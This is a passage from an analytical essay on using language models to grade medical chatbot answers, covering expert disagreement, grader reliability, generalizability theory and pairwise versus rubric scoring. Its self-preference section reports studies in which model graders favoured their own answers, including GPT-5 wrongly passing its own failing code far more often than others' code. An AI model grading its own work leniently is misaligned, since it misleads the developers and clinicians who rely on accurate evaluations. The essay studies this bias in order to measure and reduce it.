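of the variation in whether a particular pair disagreed. The 3% is small beside 36% too, but not as small as beside 100%. (The comparison is rough, because the 3% comes from a different measure of fit.)

### The highest agreement a grader could reach

Suppose 70% of physicians would say that the warfarin reply explains the interaction. Two physicians picked at random would then agree 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, of the time. A grader that always marks this criterion "met" would agree with a random physician 70% of the time, which is the highest rate any grader can reach.

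By the same reasoning, the ceiling for raw agreement with one physician on HealthBench is between 78% and 87%. It is 78% if physicians are evenly divided on some cases and unanimous on the rest, and 87% if a small minority of the same size dissents on every case.

So expert disagreement limits a grader's measured accuracy, but the limit is higher than the agreement between two experts. On GDPval, likewise, the grader could have exceeded the 71% agreement between experts. A grader can pass the human figure without knowing more medicine than the physicians if it predicts the majority verdict more consistently than an individual physician does. *MeditronFO* (2026), which describes a set of open medical models, reports that the grader Gemma-4-31B passed the human figure on HealthBench, with a macro F1 of 0.698 against physicians' verdicts, compared with 0.672 for physicians against each other.

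Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that GPT-4.1 scored only 0.71 on this measure more because physicians disagree with each other than because GPT-4.1 grades poorly. They may be right, but GPT-4.1 could get the same score if physicians agreed more and it made more mistakes.

### Graders and panels of physicians

Having more physicians per answer makes the comparison fairer. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* introduces MedQADE, a benchmark with ten physicians per answer for its core set of 200 questions. The questions are German medical flashcards with one gap to fill, and five fairly small models answered each one. The physicians, who could see the flashcard's own answer, marked each model's answer correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise.

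Two physicians agreed on 84.1% of the answers on average, with a kappa of 0.612. Agreement was much higher than on HealthBench, probably because the answers were short and the physicians had a reference. They agreed far less on how difficult the questions were.

Nine models then graded the same answers. To make the comparison fair, the researchers also compared each physician with the majority of the other nine. This gave physicians a kappa of 0.709, higher than the 0.612 because a majority is less erratic than an individual. These are the results for some of the graders:

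| Grader | Kappa with the physicians' majority | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Individual physician | 0.709 | 0.668–0.746 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.694 | 0.619–0.754 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.616 | 0.544–0.682 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.558 | 0.479–0.625 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.327 | 0.252–0.403 |

Although the first two intervals overlap, Gemini 3 Flash could still be slightly better or clearly worse than a physician. A majority vote of five models did no better than Gemini alone, even though the researchers picked the combination that fitted these 200 questions best.

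Physicians abstained more often on harder questions, with the median rate rising from 2.7% on the easiest to 13.7% on the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini didn't abstain on any of the 19,000 answers in the full benchmark. Gemini's near-tie is more impressive because the kappas leave out abstentions, so physicians could skip answers they felt unsure about while Gemini judged them all. But a hospital couldn't use abstentions from either model to decide which verdicts a physician should check.

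MedQADE tested mostly small, cheap graders. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 as graders of longer clinical answers that physicians had already scored for earlier studies.

| Task | Two physicians agree | Best of the three graders agrees with physicians |
|---|---|---|
| *NEJM* Healer cases | 77% | 82% (Claude) |
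| Emergency department cases | 88% | 91% (Claude) |
| Landmark diagnostic cases | 67% | 68% (Gemini) |
| *NEJM* case conferences | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| Grey Matters management cases | 95% | 84% (Claude) |

Picking the best grader for each task overstates how well the models grade, because nobody knows in advance which grader will be best. On the landmark cases, which have a 19-point rubric, Gemini agreed with physicians on 68% of answers, while Claude and GPT-5 agreed on only 28% and 30%. Gemini gave an average score of 74%, the same as the physicians, but Claude gave 57%. On the case conferences, all three models graded more harshly than the physicians. A developer who has validated a grader on one clinical task therefore can't assume that it is calibrated for the next.

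Buckley and colleagues fine-tuned an open model with 32 billion parameters on between 2 and 46 physician-scored cases per task. This raised its agreement with physicians by 4 to 15 percentage points. On three of the five tasks, it then agreed with physicians at least as much as they agreed with each other. Giving the same model scored examples in the prompt didn't help consistently.

### Near-perfect agreement with one expert

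The highest agreement between model graders and experts comes from a study with a single expert verdict on each criterion. Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026), in *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models*, had clinicians write five difficult cases, such as a woman with pre-eclampsia, severe asthma and twins, along with 184 criteria. GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered all five cases, so the experts made 552 verdicts. The same three models also graded the answers and agreed with the experts on 92.8% to 94.6% of the verdicts.

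The experts marked 211 of the 552 as met, so a grader that marked every one "not met" would have agreed with them 62% of the time. Ismail and colleagues don't report kappa, but if the graders marked "met" about as often as the experts did, kappa would be roughly 0.85 to 0.89. That is far above the agreement between physicians on HealthBench or MedQADE.

One reason may be that the criteria are very specific. It is easier to tell whether an answer calls labetalol a relative contraindication in asthma than whether it communicates clearly. Another may be that when at least two of the three graders disagreed with an expert, the expert reviewed the case again before giving a final verdict. If the reported agreement uses the final verdicts, every verdict an expert changed raised it. Nobody rechecked cases where the expert and the graders had made the same mistake.

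The study also had no second independent expert, so it can't show how much experts would have disagreed. Ismail and colleagues use the graders to flag verdicts for review and leave the final decision to the expert.

### Self-preference

In both MedQADE and the study by Ismail and colleagues, some models graded their own answers. A grader could agree well with experts overall and still overrate its own answers, which matters most when the scores of two leading models are close.

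MedQADE compared each grader's verdicts on its own answers with the average verdict of graders from other model families on the same answers. Four of five models called their own answers correct more often than the other graders did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, did so 4 points less often. In five of six cases, graders also favoured answers from a related model, by 4 to 12 points.

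This method controls for the quality of the answers but not for leniency. A grader that marks answers correct 10 points more often than other graders do, whoever wrote them, will show 10 points of "self-preference" even if it doesn't favour its own answers. Part of the 8 to 16 points may therefore be leniency.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had twelve models grade one another on HealthBench and compared each grader's scores with the majority verdict of five models. To correct for a grader's general leniency or harshness, they subtracted its average deviation across all twelve. After this correction, the small Gemma 3 4B still gave itself almost 11 points too many, GPT-5 between 4 and 5, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 1.5. The Llama models showed no strong preference for themselves or each other.

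When five models set the standard, part of the bonus GPT-5 gives its own answers might be justified, if it recognised good answers that the others missed. Pombal and colleagues therefore also used tasks that a program can check. When code had failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass it if the code was its own as if it came from an unrelated model. When answers were grouped by difficulty, the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, so harder-to-spot mistakes in GPT-5's code can't explain the whole difference.

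In tests on instructions such as "no commas", open models favoured their own answers clearly more in pairwise comparison than in rubric scoring, possibly because a grader can identify its own writing more easily beside another answer. Taking the majority verdict of a panel of models from different families reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

Buckley and colleagues, however, found no systematic self-preference when they tested Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 on four of their five tasks. So the bias varies with the grader and the task, and is worth measuring each time. An easy way to avoid some of it is not to let a model be the only judge of its own answers.

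### Agreement and correctness

Raw agreement can make a careless grader look better than a careful one. Ren (2026), in *MAM-AI*, a study of a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, had five models grade 6,853 HealthBench cases with physicians' verdicts. The first column covers only cases on which the physicians agreed:

| Grader | Agrees with consensus | Recognises met criteria | Recognises unmet criteria |
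|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "met" | 85.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.7% | 96.3% | 44.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.6% | 84.0% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 70.1% | 81.9% |

GPT-5 agrees least with the physicians but catches the most unmet criteria. Someone who wants to find what an answer lacks might well prefer it to Llama 4 Maverick, which misses more than half of them. GPT-5 is also stricter than the physicians, and we can't tell from the table whether it is too strict or they were too generous.

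Two graders that agree with experts about equally well can still give different scores. Gemma-4-31B had a slightly higher macro F1 than physicians, but it scored gpt-oss-120b 6.9 points higher than GPT-4.1 did on the full HealthBench and 6.4 points lower on the subset with only consensus criteria. Because the differences run in opposite directions, no single correction would make the two graders' scores match.

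A model grader's measured agreement with experts also depends on which experts it is compared with. *ClinConsensus* compared graders with two separate groups of physicians on 82,500 verdicts. GPT-5.1's macro F1 was 0.779 against one group and 0.738 against the other.

An average can also hide failures on the answers that matter most. In *CLExEval*, Ajmal, Roy and colleagues (2026) gave four small or older model graders 142 outputs that physicians had failed, along with the correct diagnosis. GPT-4o mini approved 47.9% of the outputs, and the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1 approved every one it managed to score. The physicians' scores were fairly consistent (intraclass correlation 0.802), so expert disagreement is unlikely to be the main explanation. Current graders may do much better, but showing that would require counting missed errors separately.

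Experts can agree and be wrong. If ten physicians overlook an outdated dose and the grader notices it, every agreement statistic counts the grader as wrong. A grader trained to imitate a panel also learns the panel's habits. Buckley and colleagues suspect that their fine-tuned model was too generous in one borderline case because the physicians it had learned from were too generous.

### When a model may replace an expert

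None of these measures shows how much agreement is enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a yes-or-no test of whether the model is at least as good a stand-in for the panel as one of its members. The test needs at least three experts and usually between 50 and 100 items.

Suppose three physicians and a model each judge 100 warfarin replies as safe or unsafe. The tester sets aside one of them, Dr A, and checks for each reply whether the model or Dr A agrees with more of the other two. Ties count for both. If the model does better on 8 replies, Dr A does better on 16 and they tie on 76, the model is at least as good on 84% of replies ($\rho_{\text{model}}$ = 0.84) and Dr A on 92% ($\rho_A$ = 0.92). A paired t-test then checks whether

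$$\rho_{\text{model}} > \rho_A - \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the model being cheaper. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. With 0.2, the model has to be significantly above 0.72, and in this example it is (p ≈ 0.008), so it "wins" against Dr A. The tester repeats this for the other two physicians and corrects for running several tests. If the model wins against at least half of the experts, it passes.

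The allowance for experts is so generous that the model won even though Dr A was closer to the other physicians twice as often as the model was. An allowance this large may be fine for ranking chatbots, but it is hard to defend for checking drug doses. A cautious user can choose a smaller $\varepsilon$ or require more wins.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models from 2024 on ten datasets. On two of these, no model passed with a plain prompt, though adding a few examples to the prompt could help. Results also varied within a task. On photographs of skin lesions, the models passed when judging colour-related features but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

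The test needs the same experts to judge many of the same items, which large projects can rarely arrange. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) drops that requirement. It takes at least three human verdicts on each item, replaces one at random with the model's, and measures how much agreement within the panel falls. By default, the model passes if disagreement rises by no more than a tenth. If the panel's agreement is 0.60 (on a scale like kappa's), disagreement is 0.40 and may rise to 0.44, so agreement must be at least 0.56 after the replacement. Across 201 combinations of model and dataset, models passed in 35%, or 47% when each used its best prompt.

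Neither test works for most of HealthBench, because most cases have only two physicians. The 5.9% of cases with more than two, about 1,700, would be more than enough for the newer test if they are typical of the rest. Either test would work on MedQADE's 200 questions with ten physicians.

Both tests treat the experts' shared opinion as the standard. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no verdicts like these, the ideal grader under their test always predicts the majority vote. A pass therefore justifies using the model in place of one more physician like those on the panel, but not trusting it where the panel itself may be wrong. If the panel is badly divided, even a good grader is likely to fail the original test, because the comparisons become too noisy.

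### Telling expert disagreement from grader error

No physician in the HealthBench set judged the same case twice, so nobody knows how often physicians would contradict themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who saw the same breast biopsies twice gave the same verdict both times in only 53% of cases with atypia, a borderline finding. If physicians are nearly as inconsistent about chatbot answers, much of their disagreement is chance, and averaging more verdicts would reduce its effect.

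The same check is easy to run on model graders. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) had GPT-4.1 regrade a set of HealthBench answers on another day. Of 1,921 pairs of answers, 86.9% got the same result (win, tie or loss) both times, with a kappa of 0.765, and the overall results hardly changed.

Larger panels would also help show why physicians disagree. With only two physicians, a split can mean that the profession is evenly divided or that one of them overlooked a sentence. With ten, a grader that sides with the lone dissenter in a 9–1 vote has probably made a mistake, while neither verdict should count as an error in a 5–5 vote. Letting physicians who disagree read each other's reasons would separate oversights, which they would correct, from real differences in how they weigh risks.

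Researchers could test the effect of missing context by adding the patient's last INR to the question and having physicians judge the same answer again. If the physicians then disagree less, the missing context caused at least some of their earlier disagreement.

Only answers with known errors can expose mistakes that physicians and model graders share. An evaluator could put a wrong dose in some answers, confirm against the prescribing text that it is wrong, and count how many physicians and how many model graders miss it.

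A first study of this kind could be small. If ten physicians each judged 200 cases twice, they would produce 4,000 verdicts, about a fifteenth of the number in the HealthBench set.

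## Whether comparison makes scores more stable

Suppose "can affect your warfarin" is a borderline explanation of the interaction, and a model grader awards the 6 points for it on half of its runs. Those points are 30% of the total, so the reply's score has a standard deviation of 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, which could easily change whether the reply passes.

Now suppose that a benchmark has 500 questions, each with one such coin flip. If the flips are independent, the standard deviation of the average score is

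$$\frac{0.15}{\sqrt{500}} \approx 0.007,$$

or less than one percentage point. A grader can therefore be erratic on single answers and still produce steady averages. A developer who compares two models on 500 questions gains little from steadier single grades, while a hospital that wants to check each reply before a patient sees it gains a lot.

A model that compares the same two answers repeatedly can also give different verdicts. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare pairs of answers to 29 questions, repeating each comparison 50 times. On average, 13.6% of a grader's verdicts on a pair differed from its majority verdict. Most pairs were fairly stable, but for about a quarter of them, more than 20% of verdicts differed from the majority. It took 11 runs on average for a majority vote to have a 95% chance of matching the majority verdict from all 50.

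This was a hard test, because Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality, which averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 when the same models scored them separately. Many of the flips were probably between answers of about equal quality, so either verdict would do little harm. The order of the answers also varied at random, so some flips may have come from position bias.

### Leanings that don't average out

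Suppose model A usually writes that an antibiotic "can affect" another drug, while model B explains how. A strict grader repeatedly withholds points from A but not from B, while a lenient grader gives both models the points. The gap between the models' scores then depends on the grader, which statisticians call a *system-by-judge interaction*, and adding questions doesn't remove it.

A grader that is equally severe with everyone distorts a ranking less than one that favours one side. If A deserves 70 points and B deserves 68, a grader that takes 10 points off both gives them 60 and 58, and A is still 2 points ahead. A grader that adds 4 points to B's score gives them 70 and 72, which puts B ahead. Grading another 5,000 questions with the same bias would make this wrong ranking look more certain.

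Models can differ greatly in severity. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), models marked 977 essays from ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human marks and the most severe 189 points below. The choice of model could therefore decide whether a student gets the mark they need, but if one model marks everyone, its severity doesn't change the students' order.

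Many studies of grader agreement don't separate severity from leaning. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, reports that scores for the same answer varied two to four times as much between three graders as between repeated runs of one grader. Some of that variation was due to severity, since Mistral Large 3 gave an average score of 0.898 on one measure and GPT-4o mini gave 0.823. *CyclicJudge* (2026) attributes more than 94% of the variance in benchmark averages on MT-Bench, a set of general chatbot questions, to differences between graders, but that figure also seems to include severity.

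The same problem affects studies of rubrics. In *Autorubric* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash gave the same verdict on 78.5% of 2,793 checks of individual criteria. In 452 of the 600 disagreements, Gemini marked the criterion as met and Claude didn't. The disagreements were therefore mostly due to Claude being stricter, which wouldn't change the ranking of the three systems tested if the difference were equally large for all of them.

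In *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online medical consultations, three graders from different companies applied 1,797 criteria to answers in 200 cases, and their average scores differed by less than 3%. This is encouraging for clinical rubrics, but all the answers came from one model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the check can't show whether any grader favours a particular system.

### A variance model for graded benchmarks

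Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, separates these effects with a method from educational testing called generalizability theory. The score that system $s$ gets on question $q$ from grader (or "judge") $g$ in run $r$ is

$$y_{sqgr} = m + d_s + d_q + d_g + d_{qg} + d_{sq} + d_{sg} + d_{sqg} + d_{sqgr},$$

where $m$ is the overall average and each other term is a deviation from it:

| Term | Meaning | Effect on the gap between two systems |
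|---|---|---|
| $d_s$ | The system's general quality | The part to measure |
| $d_q$ | How easy the question is | Cancels |
| $d_g$ | How lenient the grader is in general | Cancels |
| $d_{qg}$ | How lenient the grader is on this question | Cancels |
| $d_{sq}$ | The system's strength on this question | Shrinks with more questions |
| $d_{sg}$ | The grader's leaning towards this system | Shrinks only with more graders |
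| $d_{sqg}$ | The grader's reaction to this system's answer here | Shrinks with more questions or graders |
| $d_{sqgr}$ | Chance differences between runs | Shrinks with more questions, graders or runs |

Three terms cancel because both systems answer the same questions and have the same graders. Severity still matters to a hospital that sets a minimum score, or to a developer who changes graders between models. But when the same grader scores the systems being ranked, subtracting two pointwise scores already removes severity. Any benefit from comparison must then come from reducing the effect of leanings or from separating answers that would get the same score.

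Each remaining term has a variance, written $\sigma^2$. With $n_q$ questions, $n_g$ graders and $n_r$ runs, the error variance of a system's average is

$$\sigma_\delta^2 = \frac{\sigma_{sg}^2}{n_g} + \frac{1}{n_q}\left(\sigma_{sq}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{sqg}^2}{n_g} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{n_g n_r}\right),$$

where $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance between runs. Reliability is the share of the variation in systems' averages that comes from real differences between them, or $\sigma_s^2/(\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_\delta^2)$. By convention, 0.8 is good enough.

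The number of questions divides every term except the leaning. With one grader and an unlimited number of questions, the other three terms vanish, and reliability can't exceed

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_{sg}^2}.$$

This is the single-judge ceiling. Suppose that systems' true averages have a standard deviation of 6 points out of 100 ($\sigma_s^2 = 36$), a grader's leanings have one of 3 points ($\sigma_{sg}^2 = 9$), and the other terms add up to 600 for a single question:

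| Questions | Error variance with one grader | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9 + 20 = 29 | 0.55 |
| 300 | 9 + 2 = 11 | 0.77 |
| 3,000 | 9 + 0.2 = 9.2 | 0.80 |
| Unlimited | 9 | 0.80 |

Averaging two graders' scores halves the error variance that comes from the grader, from 9 to 4.5. With 300 questions, the total error variance is then at most 6.5 and reliability is at least 0.85. One grader couldn't reach that reliability with any number of questions.

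### Ceilings for pointwise scores

Anand estimated these variances from about 350,000 judgments. Nine graders scored every answer from 42 systems (14 models with three prompt setups each) three times on a general scale from 0 to 5. The questions came from three public chatbot benchmarks and a set that Anand had screened for questions on which systems' scores differ a lot. They cover general subjects such as writing and reasoning, and the study included no clinical benchmark.

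The nine graders included a deliberately weak model, an outdated one, and a second copy of one model from a different provider. Anand treats the other six, all current models, as the main panel:

| Question set | Ceiling, nine graders | Ceiling, six current graders | Current graders needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 3 |
| Screened set | 0.746 | 0.929 | 1 |
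| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 1 |

(The last column assumes 30 questions and three runs.) So pointwise scoring by a single model can be quite reliable if the graders are good and the questions are well chosen.

The ceiling also depends on which systems are in the test, because a grader's leanings matter more when the systems are close. On MT-Bench, prompt setups accounted for more than half of the system variance, and counting only differences between models lowers the nine-grader ceiling from 0.600 to 0.404. Choosing between leading models is therefore harder. When Anand kept only ten of them, real differences between systems made up 1.9% to 4.2% of the variance in scores on three of the four sets.

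Adding graders works about as well as the formula predicts if they are different models. The two copies of one model disagreed only 1.4% to 5.0% as much as different current models did, so grading twice with the same model barely reduces the effect of its biases. With 120 gradings per system, the best plan for MT-Bench was four graders, 30 questions and one run. One run was best at every budget Anand examined. Yagubyan's 11 runs make sense when the verdict on a particular pair matters, but they are a poor use of money for a benchmark average.

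Rerunning a grader can also make it look more consistent than it is if the software returns a stored copy of the earlier response. This happened in 99.8% of Anand's first repeat gradings and made the graders look perfectly consistent.

### The pairwise ceiling

Anand then tested comparison on a smaller scale. Four graders compared the answers of 12 systems with those of GPT-4o mini on 24 questions, twice in each order, for a total of 4,608 verdicts. After the removal of incomplete data, 11 systems were left. The variance of their win rates was 0.0801 and the variance from leanings was 0.0011, so the ceiling was

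$$\frac{0.0801}{0.0801 + 0.0011} \approx 0.986,$$

with a 95% interval from 0.934 to 1.000.

Anand attributes the low ceilings to pointwise scoring rather than to model graders in general, since even the bottom of this interval is above "every pointwise ceiling we measured (0.600–0.798)". But that range leaves out most of the results for the six current graders, which go up to 0.929. Comparison's ceiling is still higher than those, but by a smaller margin. Without the models from 2023, comparison's ceiling was 0.954 to 0.974, and the lower end of the interval fell to 0.824, below three of the four six-grader ceilings. Anand also reports no pointwise ceiling for the same 11 systems on the same questions, so differences in the systems or questions could explain part of the gap.

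Comparison's advantage seems to come from spreading the systems further apart, since the leanings were about equally large relative to each scale. The standard deviation between systems was about 28 percentage points for win rates, and the standard deviation of the leanings was about 3.3 points. For pointwise scores on MT-Bench with nine graders, the corresponding figures work out at 4.2% and 3.4% of the scale, so comparison spread the systems almost seven times as far apart.

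Part of that spread comes from including systems as weak as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Comparison can also turn a small but consistent advantage into a large one. A system whose answers are slightly better than the anchor's on nearly every question might average 4.2 to the anchor's 4.0 but win 80% of the comparisons.

A ceiling of 0.986 means that one grader can put very unequal systems in order. It doesn't mean that one grader can separate two similar ones. Even with unlimited questions, the leanings alone produce an uncertainty in the gap between two win rates of

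$$1.96\sqrt{2 \times 0.0011} \approx 0.09.$$

A gap of less than about 9 percentage points could therefore be due to the choice of grader. Anand puts the smallest detectable gap with 500 questions at 10.1 points. Anand also collected 53 improvements in win rate from published papers. The median was 7.0 points, and 37 were too small to detect with one grader. All 17 published improvements in pointwise MT-Bench scores were also too small to detect.

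Comparison also adds an error that pointwise scoring doesn't have. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. This advantage varied from system to system, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and a maximum of 25, so showing the candidate first every time could change the ranking. The ceiling of 0.986 is for win rates averaged over both orders.

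### Advice compared with a human reply

Anand used a small model's answer as the anchor. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, used a human reply, which is closer to comparing an AI model's answer with a physician's. They collected requests for personal advice from Reddit, along with highly rated replies from other users, and asked how closely AI-written advice matched the human reply's approach. For example, one person might need comfort, while another might need to be challenged.

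Two model graders, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, judged six pieces of AI advice for each of 300 situations. In the separate method, they scored each reply by itself, including the human one, on how comforting it was and how well it supported the person's own judgment. A program then calculated how far the AI advice's scores were from the human reply's. In the direct method, the graders saw the advice beside the human reply and judged the differences.

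The two graders' preferences among the six replies correlated at 0.71 with the direct method and 0.36 with separate scores. Kumar and colleagues used the Spearman–Brown formula to translate this into a number of judgments. If one judgment has a reliability of $r$, the average of $k$ has

$$r_k = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}.$$

The direct method needs 1.6 judgments to reach 0.8, while the separate method needs about 7. The direct method was also closer to human rankings, with 73% accuracy compared with 63% to 69%.

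The advantage may be somewhat smaller than these figures suggest, because the direct scores were averages over both orders. If the 0.71 already reflects two judgments, the same formula gives a single judgment a reliability of about 0.55, which is still well above 0.36.

These results concern how closely the advice matched the approach of the human reply. For overall quality, which included tone, truthfulness and potential harm, scoring replies separately was already fairly reliable. The two graders' scores correlated at 0.59 for replies from the same model and 0.78 between models. The study therefore supports direct comparison for judging similarity to a reference, but gives much less reason to expect the same gain when a grader decides whether a reply about warfarin is good.

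### Breaking ties

A comparison can also separate two answers that get the same score. Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PERSEVALBENCH* with 403 pairs of answers meant to differ only in how they used information from earlier in a conversation. In one conversation, a user first insists on a fully online degree but later says some classes on campus would be fine. One answer takes this change into account, while the other recommends only online courses.

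Five model graders either rated each answer from 1 to 5 or chose the better one from the pair. These are their average results:

| Result | Separate ratings | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Better answer ahead | 63.0% | 89.0% |
| Tie | 35.9% | – |
| Worse answer ahead | 1.1% | 11.0% |

The separate ratings rarely put the worse answer ahead, and most of their failures were ties. Counting each tie as half a correct verdict raises the ratings' score to 81% and cuts direct comparison's lead from 26 points to 8. If the graders kept all their correct verdicts when they compared directly, they must have resolved about 72% of the ties correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

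A finer scale might have separated some of the tied answers without comparison. The pairs were also unusually well suited to comparison, because the answers in each pair had one important difference, which stands out when they are side by side. Two real replies to the warfarin patient would differ in many ways, and the grader would have to weigh, for example, a missing INR check in one against a clearer explanation in the other. Liu and colleagues caution that the result doesn't show that graders can judge an answer by itself.

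The 8-point lead is in the same range as the attorneys' 13-point lead in JudgmentBench, which also counts ties as half. But Nagl cites a test on US law exams in which a pairwise grader with the rubric did about as well as ordinary rubric scoring. Perhaps comparison adds less once the grader has a detailed standard.

### Better pointwise scoring

Supporters of pointwise scoring can object that Anand's general scale from 0 to 5 is a weak version of the method. Anand tested this objection by grading MT-Bench answers with the benchmark's own instructions, which use a scale from 1 to 10 and include reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding questions. On the same systems and questions, with the same eight graders, the ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798, and the number of graders needed for a reliability of 0.8 fell from 18 to 3.

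Rewriting the instructions therefore produced about half of the improvement from 0.623 to 0.986. Anand changed the wording, the scale and the reference answers together, so any of them could have caused that gain. The reference answers are a good candidate, because graders in Lin's exam experiment agreed much less once they no longer had the official answer.

Unlike HealthBench, neither version used separate criteria for each question. When Anand screened questions, a checklist separated systems about a quarter as well as the general scale, and Anand dropped it. The trial had only five systems and one grader, and the checklist wasn't written by physicians for each case.

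More direct evidence for criteria in health comes from RubricsTree, a Google system that Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built to grade the answers of a personal health assistant. It contains more than 100 yes-or-no criteria arranged as a tree. For each question, a model follows the relevant branches and picks the criteria that apply, and a grader then checks the answer against them. Zhang and colleagues compared it with an existing method that rates answers on broad principles:

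| Measure | Broad principles | RubricsTree |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with experts (intraclass correlation) | 0.291 | 0.876 |
| Variance between runs | 0.005–0.018 | 0.002–0.005 |

If both methods score answers from 0 to 1, those variances correspond to standard deviations of about 0.07 to 0.13 for broad principles and 0.04 to 0.07 for RubricsTree. RubricsTree was also more consistent in all 19 settings that Zhang and colleagues tried, which included different temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's output is) and four Gemini models as graders.

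Some of this gain is to be expected from splitting a grade into many small verdicts. Low variance between runs can also mean that a grader barely distinguishes between answers. In Lin's experiment, repeated marks varied least on the questions without a published marking standard, where the graders gave nearly every answer the same mark. RubricsTree does react to bad answers. When Zhang and colleagues gave the health assistant false data about the user, RubricsTree lowered the score in at least 97% of cases, compared with 49% to 58% for the broad principles.

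The study is limited as evidence for physicians' criteria because only one of its six experts was a physician. All the graders came from the Gemini family, so it also can't show how graders from other companies would score answers. It didn't test pairwise comparison, but it shows that specific criteria can give much steadier scores than vague ones, so a fair test of pairwise comparison in medicine has to measure it against a good rubric.

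### Stable rankings that are wrong

The ceiling measures how much graders agree about systems, so a preference they all share, such as one for long answers, counts as real quality in the variance model.

Anand checked reliability against expert judgment on SummEval, a set of news summaries rated by three experts. Going from one grader and 10 articles to nine graders and 50 articles raised reliability from 0.711 to 0.959, but the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) with the experts rose only from 0.596 to 0.710. The larger design matched the experts' choice of the three best systems no more often than the smaller one, and both did only slightly better than chance.

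Model graders leaned less than the experts. The variance from leanings, relative to the real differences between systems, was 0.07 to 0.13 for model graders and 0.34 for experts. The ceiling formula limits the reliability of one expert to 1/(1 + 0.34), or 0.75, and that of one model grader to about 0.9. So replacing model graders with a single physician could make a ranking less stable, even if the physician knows more.

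Nagl describes a clearer example of shared judgment, from a study of Thai bar exam answers that three examiners had interpreted differently where the grading rules gave no guidance. Of 26 model graders, 22 gave scores that matched or came close to the majority's interpretation, and none reproduced the minority's, although it was defensible. Adding more model graders would have made the majority's score more stable without showing that the minority was wrong.

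### The missing clinical experiment

None of these studies grades the same clinical answers both with a good rubric and by direct comparison, using several systems and several graders. OpenAI has much of the material for such a test, because specialists have checked the rubrics in HealthBench Professional and physicians have answered its questions.

An experiment could use 200 of those questions, ten systems and six graders from at least three companies. The systems should be close in quality, because those are the ones that people find hard to rank. Each grader would judge every answer in five ways:

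- on a general scale, with nothing else to look at
- on the same scale, with the physician's answer as a reference
- against the physicians' criteria, one at a time
- in comparison with another model's answer, in both orders
- in comparison with the physician's answer, in both orders

The methods would all be tested on the same systems and questions, so differences between the five ceilings would come from the methods. Ten systems and six graders would give (10 − 1) × (6 − 1), or 45, independent pieces of information about leanings, enough to estimate the variance of leanings to within about 20%. The estimate of the real differences between systems would be rougher.

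A fair test should also give each method the same number of grader calls. If a rubric has ten criteria and each takes a separate call, grading the ten systems on 200 questions takes 20,000 calls to one grader. Comparison in both orders takes 4,000, so 20,000 calls would allow five different graders and cut the variance from graders' leanings to a fifth. A rubric that needs only one call per answer would reverse this advantage.

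Physicians would then have to rank a sample of the answers, without knowing which system wrote them, to show whether the steadier method is also closer to their judgment. If scoring on a general scale with the physician's answer as a reference worked as well as comparing directly with that answer, the benefit would come from the physician's knowledge, and graders would not need to pick a winner.

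## Bias from order, length and style

A more consistent grading method is an improvement only if its remaining errors don't all lean the same way. Repeated grading removes noise, but it makes a biased verdict look more certain. Suppose the warfarin patient gets two replies, one that explains the interaction and one that only sounds confident. A grader with random lapses picks the better reply in 70% of runs, so a majority vote over 11 runs is right about 92% of the time. If the grader also favors confident language, it might pick the better reply in only 40% of runs. A majority vote is then right about 25% of the time with 11 runs and about 2% with 101.

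A grader can be consistent and still biased. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 model graders on pairs of chatbot answers and showed them every pair in both orders. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had test-retest reliabilities above 0.95, but the share of wins that went to the answer shown first differed from 50% by 19 percentage points for Qwen and 12.5 points for Gemini.

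### Confident, wordy and flattering answers

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether pairwise comparison is more open to such biases than scoring each answer separately. They used 400 questions, each with three formatting rules that a program can check. GPT-4 wrote answers that followed all the rules, then rewrote them to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering while still following the rules. Four open models, one small and one large from each of the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, graded the answers on format alone.

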